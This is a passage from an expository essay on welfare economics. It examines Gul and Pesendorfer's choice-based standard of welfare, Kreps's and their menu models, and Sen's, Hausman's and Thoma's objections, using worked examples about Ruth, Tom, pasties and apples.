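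Gul and Pesendorfer also distinguish two uses of welfare analysis. They call the neuroeconomists' use "a form of social activism", because neuroeconomists recommend that people change their preferences or that someone in authority intervene on their behalf. In standard welfare economics, they write, economists take preferences as given and evaluate economic institutions. A standard economist studying Ruth's station would take her preferences about pasties as given, and might ask whether a second kiosk would let travellers and shopkeepers reach a bargain that all of them would choose over the present one.

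### Keeping options open

An economist who accepts only choices as evidence still has to deal with findings like Tom's. Gul and Pesendorfer take their method from David Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), a paper on a different subject. Kreps studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it, like someone who picks a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunch.

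In standard theory, a menu is worth as much as its best item. If Ruth likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then adding everything in B to A makes no difference to her, because nothing in B is better than the best item in A. Someone who is unsure what she will want later breaks this rule. Pesendorfer's slides give the example of a person who might win a lottery and has to decide whether to keep open the option of buying an expensive car.

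Suppose Ruth has an even chance of winning the draw. The car is worth 10 to her if she wins and 0 if she loses, while going without is worth 4 either way. Committing to buy the car is therefore worth 5 on average. If she can decide after the draw, she buys the car only if she wins, which gives her 7 on average. She therefore strictly prefers the menu with both options to either option alone.

In this example an observer can see whether she won. Kreps allowed for uncertainty that nobody else can see, such as not knowing what mood one will be in. He valued a menu A by the formula

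U(A) = the sum, over all states s, of the highest uₛ(x) available in A,

where each state s is a way she might feel later and uₛ is her utility function if she does. He then found the conditions on menu choices that are equivalent to this formula. A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one that it contains. And if adding some options to a menu would not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first would not improve that either. If soup adds nothing to a choice of pasty or salad, it adds nothing to a choice of pasty, salad or sandwich.

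The slides recommend this as the way to bring psychology into economics. Kreps started from a psychological idea, that people like to keep their options open, and defined it by the choices it leads to. A reader of the formula may imagine Ruth picturing her future moods, but an observer tests only whether her choices satisfy the two conditions. If they do, the formula represents those choices whether or not she pictures anything.

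### Temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, did the same for people who want fewer options. Their example is someone who in the morning prefers a healthy vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She might go to a vegetarian restaurant so that she can't order one. If she has to eat somewhere that serves both, she might give in, or she might make the effort to resist and eat the vegetarian dish.

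Their formula for the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima range over the options in A. The function u ranks meals as she would rank them if she could commit to one in the morning, and v measures how tempting each meal is at lunchtime. Once she sits down, she picks whatever has the highest u + v. The formula then gives her the u of the meal she eats, minus the gap in v between the most tempting meal on the menu and the one she eats. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this gap as the cost of self-control.

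Suppose Ruth can have a salad or a burger for lunch, with u(salad) = 5, v(salad) = 0, u(burger) = 2 and v(burger) = 2. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 to her, and one that serves only burgers is worth 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If the restaurant serves both, u + v is 5 for the salad and 4 for the burger, so she eats the salad. But she still has to resist the burger's temptation of 2, so the menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3. The table shows what happens when the burger is more or less tempting.

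| v(burger) | Value of {salad} | Value of {salad, burger} | Value of {burger} | What she eats when both are on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | The salad, with no effort |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | The salad, at a cost of 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | The burger |

When v(burger) is 4, resisting would lower her utility by 4, leaving her with 1, so she does better to give in and get 2. In general, she resists as long as doing so lowers her utility by less than 3, which is how much more the salad is worth to her than the burger.

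These values have a meaning that Ruth's utility numbers for bread and milk lacked, because the options in the paper include lotteries. The value 3 lies a third of the way from 2 to 5. So when v(burger) is 2, an observer could offer Ruth a choice between a restaurant that serves both meals and one that rolls a die and gives her the salad one time in three and the burger otherwise, and she should be indifferent.

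An observer can learn from people's choices between menus that they want to avoid temptation, without asking them. Suppose two restaurants differ only in that one also serves burgers, and Ruth pays a little extra to book the other. She has chosen {salad} over {salad, burger}. Nobody who valued a menu by its best item would pay to remove an option, so the observer can infer that the burger tempts her. If she would also choose {salad, burger} over {burger}, she must expect to resist. Her choice at lunch alone would not reveal the temptation, since she eats the salad whether or not the burger tempts her.

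The same method works for Tom. On Monday, someone could also offer him the option of waiting until Friday to decide. If he would rather commit to the £15 than wait, the £10 is a temptation for him. Gul and Pesendorfer say that choices of this kind give "a subjective notion of self-interest", because people make them before the temptation arises. They admitted in 2002 that few studies had looked for a preference for commitment. In one, Klaus Wertenbroch found that people buy tempting goods in smaller quantities even when larger ones are cheaper per unit. In another, he and Dan Ariely found that many students chose to set themselves deadlines for class assignments.

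The main axiom behind the formula, *Set Betweenness*, requires that if Ruth likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then she likes the two menus combined no more than A and no less than B. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that their formula represents a person's menu choices exactly when those choices satisfy this axiom and the standard axioms for choices among lotteries.

Set Betweenness follows from two assumptions about temptation. An option Ruth doesn't choose can never help her, and only the most tempting option on the menu can hurt her. The first assumption rules out Kreps's wish to keep options open. The second means that the effects of several temptations never add up. Suppose one café serves salad and burgers, another serves salad and cake, and a third serves all three. If each extra treat made it harder for Ruth to resist, the third café might be worse for her than either of the others,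 which Set Betweenness forbids. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged such cases but excluded them to stay close to the standard model. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued that the axiom excludes too many kinds of temptation. Both positions are compatible with choice as the only standard, because they differ only on which patterns of choice to allow.

In this model, an economist can apply the choice standard and still support some restrictions. If Ruth would choose {salad} over {salad, burger}, then by that standard she is better off when someone takes the burgers away. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that temptation may explain why governments ban or regulate some gambling but not the stock market. Casinos pay out at once and shares pay out later, so a person tempted only by immediate rewards might welcome limits on casinos but gain nothing from limits on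 shares.

In the older approach to time-inconsistency, which goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955, a person is treated as a series of selves with different preferences, each of whom plans around what the later ones will do. Removing the burger then benefits the morning self but harms the lunchtime self, so it is never a clear improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer say that in their model the person has one set of preferences throughout and is "unambiguously better off" without the temptation. Yet they show that when the person always gives in, their model and Strotz's imply the same behaviour.

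This is awkward for them. If the content of a theory is what it implies for choice, two theories that imply the same choices have the same content, and no choice can explain why only one of them counts the removal of the burger as a clear gain. The difference comes from the decision to let Ruth's morning choice of menu speak for her. It may be a sensible decision, since in the morning she can think about lunch without craving anything. But Gruber and Kőszegi also sided with the earlier point of view, and Gul and Pesendorfer need a reason for doing so that the choices do not contain. (The economist Douglas Bernheim makes a related objection, that finding preferences that fit conflicting choices does not settle which choices to respect.)

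### From a definition to a recommendation

Suppose an economist tells the council that closing the burger stall would make Ruth better off, and that nobody else uses it or would miss it. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, the claim about Ruth means that she would choose in the morning to have the stall closed. But the council wants to know whether it should close the stall. To answer that, the economist needs a further premise that the definition does not supply, such as that the council should give people what they would choose when doing so harms nobody.

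Defining welfare as choice is like a bakery defining "fresh" bread as bread it baked in the last two days. Nobody could disprove the bakery's definition, but customers could ask whether they want bread that is fresh in that sense, and they might complain that the bakery was relying on the word's ordinary meaning. Economists who define welfare as choice face a similar complaint, because a council told that Ruth would be "better off" will think her life would go better. Rubinstein and Salant describe a person who always chooses whatever makes her least happy. By the economists' definition, she is as well off as she can be. The example does not refute the definition, but it shows how far it is from what people ordinarily mean by "better off".

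No experiment can disprove a definition of welfare, so being impossible to disprove gives Gul and Pesendorfer's definition no advantage over others, such as happiness or the satisfaction of the plans people make in advance. Their case would be stronger if neuroeconomists offered no alternative, as stated in the slides, but Gruber and Kőszegi did offer one, which Gul and Pesendorfer describe in their 2002 paper. They can call it a worse definition, but they then have to explain what makes one definition of welfare better than another, which is the question that critics wanted to discuss.

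Smith argues in Noahpinion that every choice of a welfare criterion is a value judgement, so "social activism" describes the standard approach as well as its rivals. He points out that economists can combine different people's welfare in many ways, such as adding it up or looking only at the worst-off person, and that nothing objective settles which is right. As one of his readers objected, Gul and Pesendorfer were discussing how to assess each individual's welfare, so this part of his argument doesn't apply to them. But Smith's conclusion holds for individuals too, because deciding that a person's choices should count and her happiness should not is also a value judgement.

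Gul and Pesendorfer remark that standard welfare economics is integrated with the model's *positive* analysis, meaning its account of what happens rather than what ought to happen. This remark suggests a better reply, though they don't spell it out in these terms and what follows is a reconstruction. Suppose an economist finds that everyone who trades in a market would choose a different set of rules. This is a factual claim, and it raises the factual question of why the present rules survive. Perhaps the traders cannot all meet, or don't trust each other to keep to the new rules. In studying this question, the economist can use "better off" as shorthand for "would choose" without making a value judgement, as long as she recommends nothing.

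When the economist does make a recommendation, she can openly state the missing premise, which could be that an adviser has no business overruling people about their own affairs. This is a value judgement about who has the authority to decide, not about what makes a life go well. A solicitor can think a client's will unwise and still draw it up as the client wishes. Similarly, an economist could privately agree with Ruth's doctor about pasties and still refuse to count a ban on them as an improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer could then keep their contrast with Gruber and Kőszegi because, although both sides make value judgements, only the critics need someone else to decide for the smoker.

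I find no difficulty in principle with that premise where everyone affected would agree to a change.

The difficulty arises when the people affected by a policy would not all choose it. Some smokers would choose a higher tax to help them resist, and others would vote against it. Under the premise about authority, the economist may not overrule either group about their own smoking, but the tax applies to both, so the premise does not settle what the council should do. Most policies divide people in this way. The premise also justifies letting Ruth have her pasty without showing that the pasty is good for her. A defender who relies on it therefore keeps the choice standard as a rule for advisers but gives it up as an account of welfare.

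A defender of choice as the standard of welfare can argue for it from premises about people's good. Bernheim (2016) argues this way, though he defers to choices only selectively. He thinks people probably have no overall ranking of their experiences stored in their heads, and weigh the many sides of an experience against each other only when they have to, such as when making a choice or answering a question about their well-being. If so, an economist who wants to correct Ruth's choices may have no truer preference to correct them towards. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* raises a similar doubt about behavioural economists who treat people's inconsistent choices as distortions of what a rational agent inside them wants.

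These arguments support Gul and Pesendorfer's case more strongly than the definition does, but depend on claims about how people form preferences. Critics can dispute those claims, including with psychological evidence.

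## Sen's case that choices cannot be read without their reasons

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began attacking the link between choice and welfare in the 1970s. He used examples of people who choose sensibly to argue that an observer can't tell what a choice reveals without knowing, or guessing, the reason for it. Gul and Pesendorfer's opponents in neuroeconomics relied instead on evidence that people often choose badly.

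### Assumptions about motive

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, examined the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they do. Some economists had hoped to avoid that inference. In 1949 the economist Ian Little wanted to explain behaviour by referring only to behaviour, as Baccelli (2013) recalls in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*.

Suppose Ruth takes a pasty when the kiosk has one salad left. She may have wanted the pasty more, or she may have left the salad for a colleague who doesn't eat meat. Her choice alone doesn't show which, so an observer who infers that she prefers the pasty is assuming something about her motive.

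The axioms rely on a similar assumption. WARP covers many choices that nobody has watched Ruth make, so observation can't be our only reason for expecting her to satisfy it. Sen argued that the axiom seems reasonable because we imagine someone who has preferences and acts on them. If he is right, even a theory that leaves out preferences depends on them for its plausibility.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) summed up the earlier paper as arguing that the revealed preference approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because choices are not the only source of information about preference and welfare. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one. A defender could answer the first charge by showing that the other sources are unreliable, but this would not answer the second,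 because even a complete record of someone's choices would not separate the considerations behind them.

### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools* began as a lecture at Oxford in 1976. It opens with Edgeworth's statement that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth himself considered most of the people around him "impure" egoists, and Sen asks why economists kept building models on the principle. Part of his answer is that they were working on an old theoretical question about how far selfish behaviour could achieve the general good. Another part is that an economist can define a person's interests so that every choice the person makes furthers those interests. If a utility function is only a numerical summary of choices, then anyone who chooses consistently maximizes his or her own utility, including Sen's "raving altruist". Sen calls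 this approach *definitional egoism*. It provides no evidence that people are selfish, because it describes altruists and egoists in the same way.

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, using an example quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is *sympathy*. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is *commitment*. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, treat Sen's whole argument as depending on the distinction between these two motives and narrow self-interest.

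Suppose Ruth and Tom each give £20 to a campaign against torture. Tom has slept badly since he read about the prisoners, and giving helps him sleep. Ruth sleeps well whether or not she gives, and she would have enjoyed spending the £20 on dinner. She gives because she thinks she ought to. By the choice standard, both are better off for having given. This is plausible for Tom, but Ruth has given up a pleasant evening and gained nothing for herself.

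Economists can accommodate Tom fairly easily. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, credits Gary Becker with bringing altruism into models of utility, so that one person's welfare can depend on what others consume. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, says Sen came to accept that sympathy fits an extended theory of self-interest, but thinks this conclusion overlooks parts of what Sen first wrote about sympathy.

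Ruth is harder to accommodate. Osmani sets out three assumptions that Sen found in the standard model: that people's welfare depends only on their own consumption and circumstances, that their only goal is their own welfare, and that they choose only by their own goals. Becker dropped the first. Sen was most critical of the third, because he thought that commitments can restrain people's pursuit of their goals. The dispute about welfare doesn't depend on whether Ruth can act on a commitment that is not in some sense one of her goals. If ending torture is one of her goals, the second assumption is already false, and she can pursue her goals well while making herself worse off.

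Ruth may get some satisfaction from doing what she thinks right, as a defender might point out. But Osmani reports Sen's answer that people often value keeping a commitment for more than the satisfaction it gives them, and that this is why some make great sacrifices. The defender could insist that Ruth's satisfaction must have been worth more to her than the dinner, since she gave up the dinner for it. But inferring the amount of satisfaction from her choice assumes that the choice is a reliable guide to how well off she is, which is the point in dispute.

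Sen's broader complaint is that economists use one ranking for too many purposes. He lists four in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces: the ranking is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarize his idea of what should be done, and describe what he actually does. Suppose Ruth has a free Saturday. An extra shift at work would do most for her long-term interests, and a walk in the hills would make her happiest that day. She thinks she ought to sit with her sick uncle, but she watches television. A single ranking of these four options can put only one at the top. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", hence his title, "Rational Fools".

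Ruth may also wish she wanted to see her uncle more than she wanted to watch television. Osmani describes Sen's proposal for representing such wishes, a *meta-ranking*, in which a person ranks the preferences she might have. The choices between menus that Gul and Pesendorfer analyze can capture part of the same wish. If Ruth would pay to have the television out of the house on Saturdays, an observer can infer that it tempts her. But the payment does not reveal whether she is paying because the walk would make her happier or because her uncle needs her.

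An economist who uses a ranking only to predict what Ruth will do can accept all of this. Sen's complaint applies to economists who then use the same ranking, without further argument, as a measure of how well her life is going. (Hausman agrees that commitment can separate choice from welfare, but he counts duty among the things that make up a preference.)

### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) also questioned the axioms themselves. Economists had treated WARP and similar conditions as tests of *internal* consistency, which an observer can apply to a set of choices without knowing anything else. Sen called this idea "essentially confused" and argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

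His best-known example concerns a polite guest. In the version that Osmani gives, the guest will not take the last apple on the table but will happily take one if there are more. Suppose Tom is the guest and may take one apple at most. Let a₁ and a₂ be two similar apples, let n be taking nothing, and write C(A) for what he takes from menu A. His choices are

C({a₁, n}) = n

C({a₁, a₂, n}) = a₁.

Tom breaks contraction consistency because he takes a₁ from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which also offers it. He also breaks WARP because he chooses a₁ over n from the larger menu and n over a₁ from the smaller one. The first choice would require him to rank a₁ above n, and the second would require the reverse.

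Tom is a guest who likes apples but thinks it greedy to take the last one. Suppose he gives eating an apple a weight of 3, taking the last one a weight of −5, and taking nothing a weight of 0. When there is one apple, taking it scores 3 − 5 = −2, so he takes nothing. When there are two, taking one scores 3, so he takes it. Nobody who knew his reasons would call him confused, because he picks the highest-scoring option both times. In a passage that Osmani quotes, Sen says that the guest has a clear ordering for each menu but that the ordering varies with the menu, which is called *menu dependence*.

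Now suppose that Tom cares only about eating apples. One of the same two choices would then be a mistake, since he passed up an apple that he wanted and could have had. The choices are identical in both cases, so something outside them must make them sensible in one case and foolish in the other. Two choices can't contradict each other the way two statements can, because taking an apple makes no claim about the world. An observer has to interpret the choice as a claim, such as "Tom thinks an apple is better than nothing", before it can contradict anything, and that interpretation may be wrong.

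Satisfying the axioms doesn't settle the matter either. If Rubinstein and Salant's consistently unhappy chooser is trying to be happy, she fails every time.

In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (online 2012), Sen argues that it is, but accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons for using the consistency axioms. He objects to defending or interpreting them without reference to anything outside choice.

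### Learning from the menu

In another of Sen's examples, the menu gives the chooser information. Suppose a man whom Ruth barely knows invites her to tea, and she accepts. If he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have gone home. Let t be tea, h going home and k cocaine. Then

C({t, h}) = t

C({t, h, k}) = h.

Ruth violates contraction consistency because she chooses h from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. She does so because the offer of cocaine has changed her opinion of her host. The example resembles an older one by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, retold in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009). A diner orders fish when the menu lists only steak and fish. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. In his experience only good restaurants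 serve such things, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that these cases differ from that of the last apple. Ruth wants decent company, and the diner wants a good steak. We can describe both aims without mentioning the menu, which matters only as evidence of what the options are like. Tom wants to avoid taking the last apple, and we can't describe that aim without mentioning what else is on the table.

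This difference affects how much each example proves. Baccelli objects that the tea example depends on the order of the offers. If the man first offered tea or cocaine and then withdrew the cocaine, Ruth would probably still go home, since she would still know that he kept it in the house. She would then choose h from both menus and would not violate the axioms. The axioms apply to menus in no particular order, so it seems fair to compare only choices that a person makes with the same information. The objection works against the tea example but not against the apple example, because Tom will behave the same way whether he is offered the single apple before or after the pair.

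Baccelli also discusses Sen's example of a man who fasts when there is plenty to eat but eats the little there is when food is scarce, because he wants going without to be his own choice. He violates contraction consistency too. Baccelli suggests that the man really cares about which menu he faces. If he could choose between having plenty available and having only a little, he would choose plenty and then fast, and this choice breaks no axiom. Gul and Pesendorfer should welcome the suggestion, since they already use choices between menus as evidence. But an observer who didn't know why the man was fasting would have no reason to look for that choice. Baccelli concludes that Sen was too quick to say that every condition of consistency has exceptions, but that this analysis strengthens his point about needing to refer to preferences.

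### Is the last apple a different option?

Defenders of the axioms can reply that taking the last apple (ℓ) is a different option from taking an apple while leaving another (a). On this description, Tom chose n from {ℓ, n} and a from {a, n}. A single ranking, with a above n and n above ℓ, explains both choices, so they no longer violate the axioms.

The reply seems right about Tom, but it is hard to know how far to take it. If we always make the menu part of the option, so that "a pasty from a menu of five" and "a pasty from a menu of six" are different things, then no two menus share an option, and no choice from one can conflict with a choice from another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that violating the axioms becomes a "logical impossibility". Someone who took the pasty whenever the kiosk had an even number of items, and the soup whenever it had an odd number, would count as consistent.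 The observer would also lose the inferences the axioms were meant to support, because Ruth's choice of a pasty today would imply nothing about how she ranks the pasty on tomorrow's menu.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a compromise. They count choosing x from menu A and choosing x from menu B as the same option unless the two differ in a feature relevant to what the person cares about. For Tom, taking a₁ when it is the only apple differs from taking it when there are two, but taking it when there are two is the same as taking it when there are three. Even after this redescription, the axioms therefore still rule out some combinations of choices, such as Tom taking an apple from a table with two and nothing from a table with three.

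The compromise keeps the axioms testable, but somebody has to decide which differences matter to Tom. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that an economist can't do this without knowing, or having beliefs about, what concerns him. They conclude that redescribing the options reinforces Sen's argument. When someone's choices violate an axiom, either the choices are incoherent or the economist has described the options wrongly. Since people can have any number of concerns, the economist can never be certain the description is complete.

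Gul and Pesendorfer have a reasonable answer to part of this. An economist can treat Tom's politeness as a guess and test it on more choices. If he leaves the last apple at dinner but takes it when he is alone in his kitchen, that supports the guess. If he leaves it there too, he may be on a diet. On their view, the guess about his motive suggests the theory, and only his choices test it. This seems correct for prediction, so Sen's argument doesn't refute the method claim, that economists should test their theories only on choices. It does refute the idea that an economist can start from choices alone, with no view of the chooser's concerns, since even listing the options requires such a view.

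### Writing norms into the axioms

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura took a different approach in 2009, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe in detail. Bossert and Suzumura keep the options the same but change the menus. For each menu A, a social norm forbids a set of options g(A), which may be empty. The person chooses from the remaining options, and economists apply the consistency conditions to these reduced menus.

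On Tom's first menu the norm forbids the only apple, so g({a₁, n}) = {a₁}. This reduces the menu to {n}, and he takes n. On his second menu the norm forbids nothing, so he chooses from the full menu {a₁, a₂, n} and takes a₁. His choices from the two reduced menus are consistent, because he never takes n when an apple is permitted. Bossert and Suzumura concluded that their analysis "builds a bridge between rationalizability theory and Sen's criticism".

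The approach works for a guest who never breaks the rule. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people weigh norms against other things. Suppose Tom loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years, so eating one has a weight of 8. His manners count 5 against taking the last mango, which leaves a score of 8 − 5 = 3, and he takes it. Bossert and Suzumura's model cannot describe him, because it treats the forbidden mango as unavailable. Some menu-dependent concerns also don't work by forbidding things. In another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, an arbitrator considers how far each side falls short of the most it could have got. When some outcomes become unavailable, that maximum can change, and so can the settlement that seems fair, even though no rule forbids the old one.

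A model with weights instead of prohibitions could deal with both problems, but it would not answer Sen's criticism. Economists need the norm g before they can apply the axioms, and g describes what guides Tom, which is the kind of outside reference Sen said was necessary. Bossert and Suzumura may not have wanted to deny this, since they wrote of a "peaceful coexistence" between their theory and his criticism. They showed that economists can keep the formal theory once they know the norm. If they meant that this removes the need to know people's reasons, Bhattacharyya and colleagues are right to disagree.

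### Duty and welfare

Tom's apples show that sensible choices can break the axioms, but the problem for the choice standard of welfare is more serious when choices satisfy them. Suppose Ruth gives £20 to the campaign every month, whenever she can afford it. A single ranking explains all her choices, and an economist can represent it with a utility function in which giving scores higher than dinner. By the choice standard she is better off each time she gives, even though she may be worse off if she gives from commitment, as in Sen's account.

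Redescribing the options can't settle whether Ruth's choice is good *for her*. The economist could say that she prefers "doing her duty" to "dinner", which describes the choice better but doesn't show that doing her duty benefits her.

The choice standard also makes it hard to say what a sacrifice is. If Ruth is better off with whatever she would choose, she can't knowingly choose something worse for herself. Gul and Pesendorfer came close to accepting this when they wrote that it is unclear what knowingly acting against one's own interests would mean. Sen's distinction makes the meaning clear, because Ruth does this when she expects the dinner to make her life go better but gives the money away anyway.

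Sen's argument does not entitle anyone to stop Ruth from donating to the campaign. A council that banned such donations might leave her better fed and no less happy, but it would prevent her from doing something she had good reason to do. Sen's argument is therefore compatible with the premise that advisers should defer to people's choices.

The more often people act from duty, the more often the choice standard goes wrong in this way. People probably seldom act from duty when they buy bread and milk, but they do so more often at work and in families. Suppose a nurse could earn more in an easier job but stays on an understaffed ward because she thinks her patients need her. An economist who applies the choice standard will infer that she is better off on the ward at her present wage, and a hospital could cite that finding as a reason not to give her a raise.

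## Hausman's case that choice is only evidence of preference

Ruth's donations are a problem for the choice standard of welfare because she gives from duty. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's best-known objection to revealed preference applies even to someone who has no such motive and only wants a good lunch, as long as she can be wrong about what is on sale.

Suppose Ruth prefers the salad to the pasty but buys the pasty because she mistakenly thinks the salads have sold out. An observer who follows the definition of revealed preference will wrongly conclude that she prefers the pasty, because she chose it when a salad was available. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had a legitimate concern that economic theories should be testable, but wrongly took this to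 rule out any mention of subjective states.

### Choice without belief

Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) uses the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and kills himself. She is only drugged, so he could still have lived with her. An observer who infers preferences from choices alone would have to conclude that he preferred death to life with Juliet. In fact he preferred death to life without her, which was the only alternative he thought he had.

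People can also know what is on the menu but be unsure what the items are like. Suppose the kiosk has soup and pasties, and the pasties may be stale. Soup is worth 6 to Ruth and a stale pasty is worth nothing. If a fresh pasty is worth 10 to her and she thinks there is an even chance of getting one, a pasty is worth 5 on average, so she takes the soup. She also takes the soup if a fresh pasty is worth only 5 to her and she is certain the pasty is fresh. She makes the same choice in both cases, even though she prefers a fresh pasty to soup in the first and soup to a fresh pasty in the second.

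An observer could try to measure Ruth's belief separately, by offering her a bet that pays £1 if the pasty is fresh. The price she will pay indicates how likely she thinks it is, but only if she wants the pound and has nothing against betting. Asking her what she believes also requires an assumption about her preferences. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that even when Amy says she believes something, we can conclude that she does only if we assume that she aims to tell the truth, which is an assumption about what she wants. An observer therefore has to assume something about Ruth's beliefs or her preferences before he can learn about the other from her choices.

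This is easy to overlook in the theory of demand, because economists usually apply the theory where they can assume people know their options. When we inferred from Ruth's receipts that more expensive bread had made her worse off, we assumed she knew the prices and what she was buying. That inference depended on her beliefs, but we did not need to mention them because we took them to be true.

### Outcomes that nobody chooses between

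Hausman's second argument comes from game theory, which studies situations where each person's result depends on what others do. Suppose Ruth and Tom are sharing a takeaway. She picks the restaurant, and then he picks the dish.

| Ruth picks | Tom picks | Worth to Ruth | Worth to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | Curry | 4 | 1 |
| Indian | Dal | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese | Noodles | 3 | 4 |
| Chinese | Duck | 2 | 2 |

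Ruth would like curry best, but she expects Tom to order dal from the Indian restaurant and noodles from the Chinese one. So she picks the Chinese restaurant, and he orders noodles. To explain her choice, an economist has to know that Tom ranks dal above curry, or at least that Ruth thinks he does. But because she picks the Chinese restaurant, Tom never chooses between dal and curry. The table also shows Ruth ranking curry above dal, although she would never get to choose between them.

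If people had preferences only between things they choose between, nobody could fill in this table. Hausman concludes that revealed preference theory makes it impossible even to define a game, because the definition requires each player's utility for every outcome, and each player controls only part of the outcome.

The missing rankings matter for welfare too, as they did when Ruth and her colleague both went to the café they liked less. Neither ever chose where both should go, so their choices don't reveal the ranking that makes the result bad.

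Hausman argues that a person's preference about who wins an election explains her vote, even though no single voter chooses the winner. Her past votes help predict how she will vote between two new candidates only because they are evidence of what she thinks about policies and personalities.

### Everything that matters, in one ranking

Hausman thinks that economists already use a better concept of preference than the one many of them profess, and he finds it in what their theory assumes. The theory requires a complete and transitive ranking that stays fairly stable and doesn't depend on which other options are available. It also requires that preferences determine choices, so if Ruth knows which options are available, she never picks one that she ranks below another.

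That last assumption means that everything that influences Ruth's choices, apart from her beliefs and the constraints on her, has to work through her ranking. If her moral commitments influenced what she did but were not part of the ranking, the ranking wouldn't determine her choices. Hausman therefore defines a preference as a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. It is total because it counts everything the person finds relevant, subjective because it ranks the options as she understands them, and comparative because, unlike a want, it always ranks one thing relative to another.

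Nobody has a ranking that fully satisfies the theory. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. To satisfy the theory, he would have to rank complete states of the world that differ only in how many scoops he eats. Hausman treats this as an idealization, which is harmless when the circumstances that would change someone's preference don't vary among the choices an economist is studying.

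Sen wrote in *Rational Fools* that people normally use "preference" in a way that lets it be identified with being better off, and that it is also not quite unnatural to define "preferred" as "chosen". Hausman rejects both as accounts of what economists mean. His counterexample to the first is Abigail, who prefers a Republican majority in the Senate while rightly believing that it won't affect her interests, or even that a Democratic one would be better for her. He rejects the second using the arguments from belief and from games.

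Sen and Hausman also treat duty differently. When Ruth gives £20 to the campaign against torture, Sen separates her commitment from her concern for her own welfare, and he wants economists to have more than one ranking to describe the conflict. Hausman puts her sense of duty and the dinner she gave up into the same ranking, and concludes that she prefers, all things considered, to give. He objects to giving "preference" several senses because economists would lose a simple and useful scheme in which preferences, beliefs and constraints together explain what people do. He admits that the scheme is very poor for studying how people deliberate.

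Which of them is right about the word "preference" matters little to the dispute about welfare. On both accounts, Ruth's donation shows what she put first, but not what was good for her. Hausman's usage may even make this clearer, because if a ranking includes duty, spite, loyalty and concern for strangers by definition, we have no reason to expect it to match a ranking of what benefits Ruth.

Erik Angner objected in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't need such a demanding notion, and that people don't form their preferences by weighing every consideration. Hausman agrees that they don't, but replies that by an "evaluation" he means only a ranking that influences choices, which may rest on a whim and might collapse if the person thought about it longer. This meets Angner's objection, but it also makes preferences a less convincing guide to what is good for someone.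 People find it plausible that Ruth benefits from getting what she prefers partly because they imagine that she has thought about it.

### Preferences redefined as choices

A defender of revealed preference can accept that preferences in the everyday sense are mental and still propose that economists use the word for something else. In his chapter for the 2008 volume that opens with Gul and Pesendorfer's essay, Hausman wrote that it was unclear what reducing preference to hypothetical choice "would accomplish". Clarke quotes this remark in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (2016) as a challenge that defenders ought to meet. Johanna Thoma took up the same challenge in 2021.

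Thoma proposes that when an economist ascribes to someone a preference for one option over another, this means only that the person does or would choose the first over the second from some specified menu. She thinks this lets economists avoid specifying what causes choice, so their theory doesn't depend on any disputed account of how people decide, and it applies to agents who decide in quite different ways. She also doubts that people have the mental rankings the theory would otherwise need. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting. Thoma thinks people seldom form attitudes that detailed, and that on the quiet day the woman just wants coffee.

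Hausman answers that choices are no more detailed than attitudes. The woman's choices are just coffee one day and tea the next, and someone who had watched her for months would still be surprised when she drank tea on a quiet day because of a sore throat. An economist who wants to predict what she'll drink has to include the meeting in the description of her options, whichever account of preference is right. Hausman seems right about this. Both accounts need detailed options because they assume that rankings don't change with context, which is an idealization.

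Thoma answers the argument from belief more resourcefully, by describing the menu as the chooser believes it to be. If Ruth thinks the salad has gone, the economist should record her as choosing from a menu without salad, so her purchase reveals nothing about how she ranks salad. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, the economist shouldn't record a taste for wasabi. Thoma adds that the description should include any feature Sam thinks an option has, if believing otherwise would change his choice. On this proposal, preferences are choices given certain beliefs, and Romeo is no longer a counterexample.

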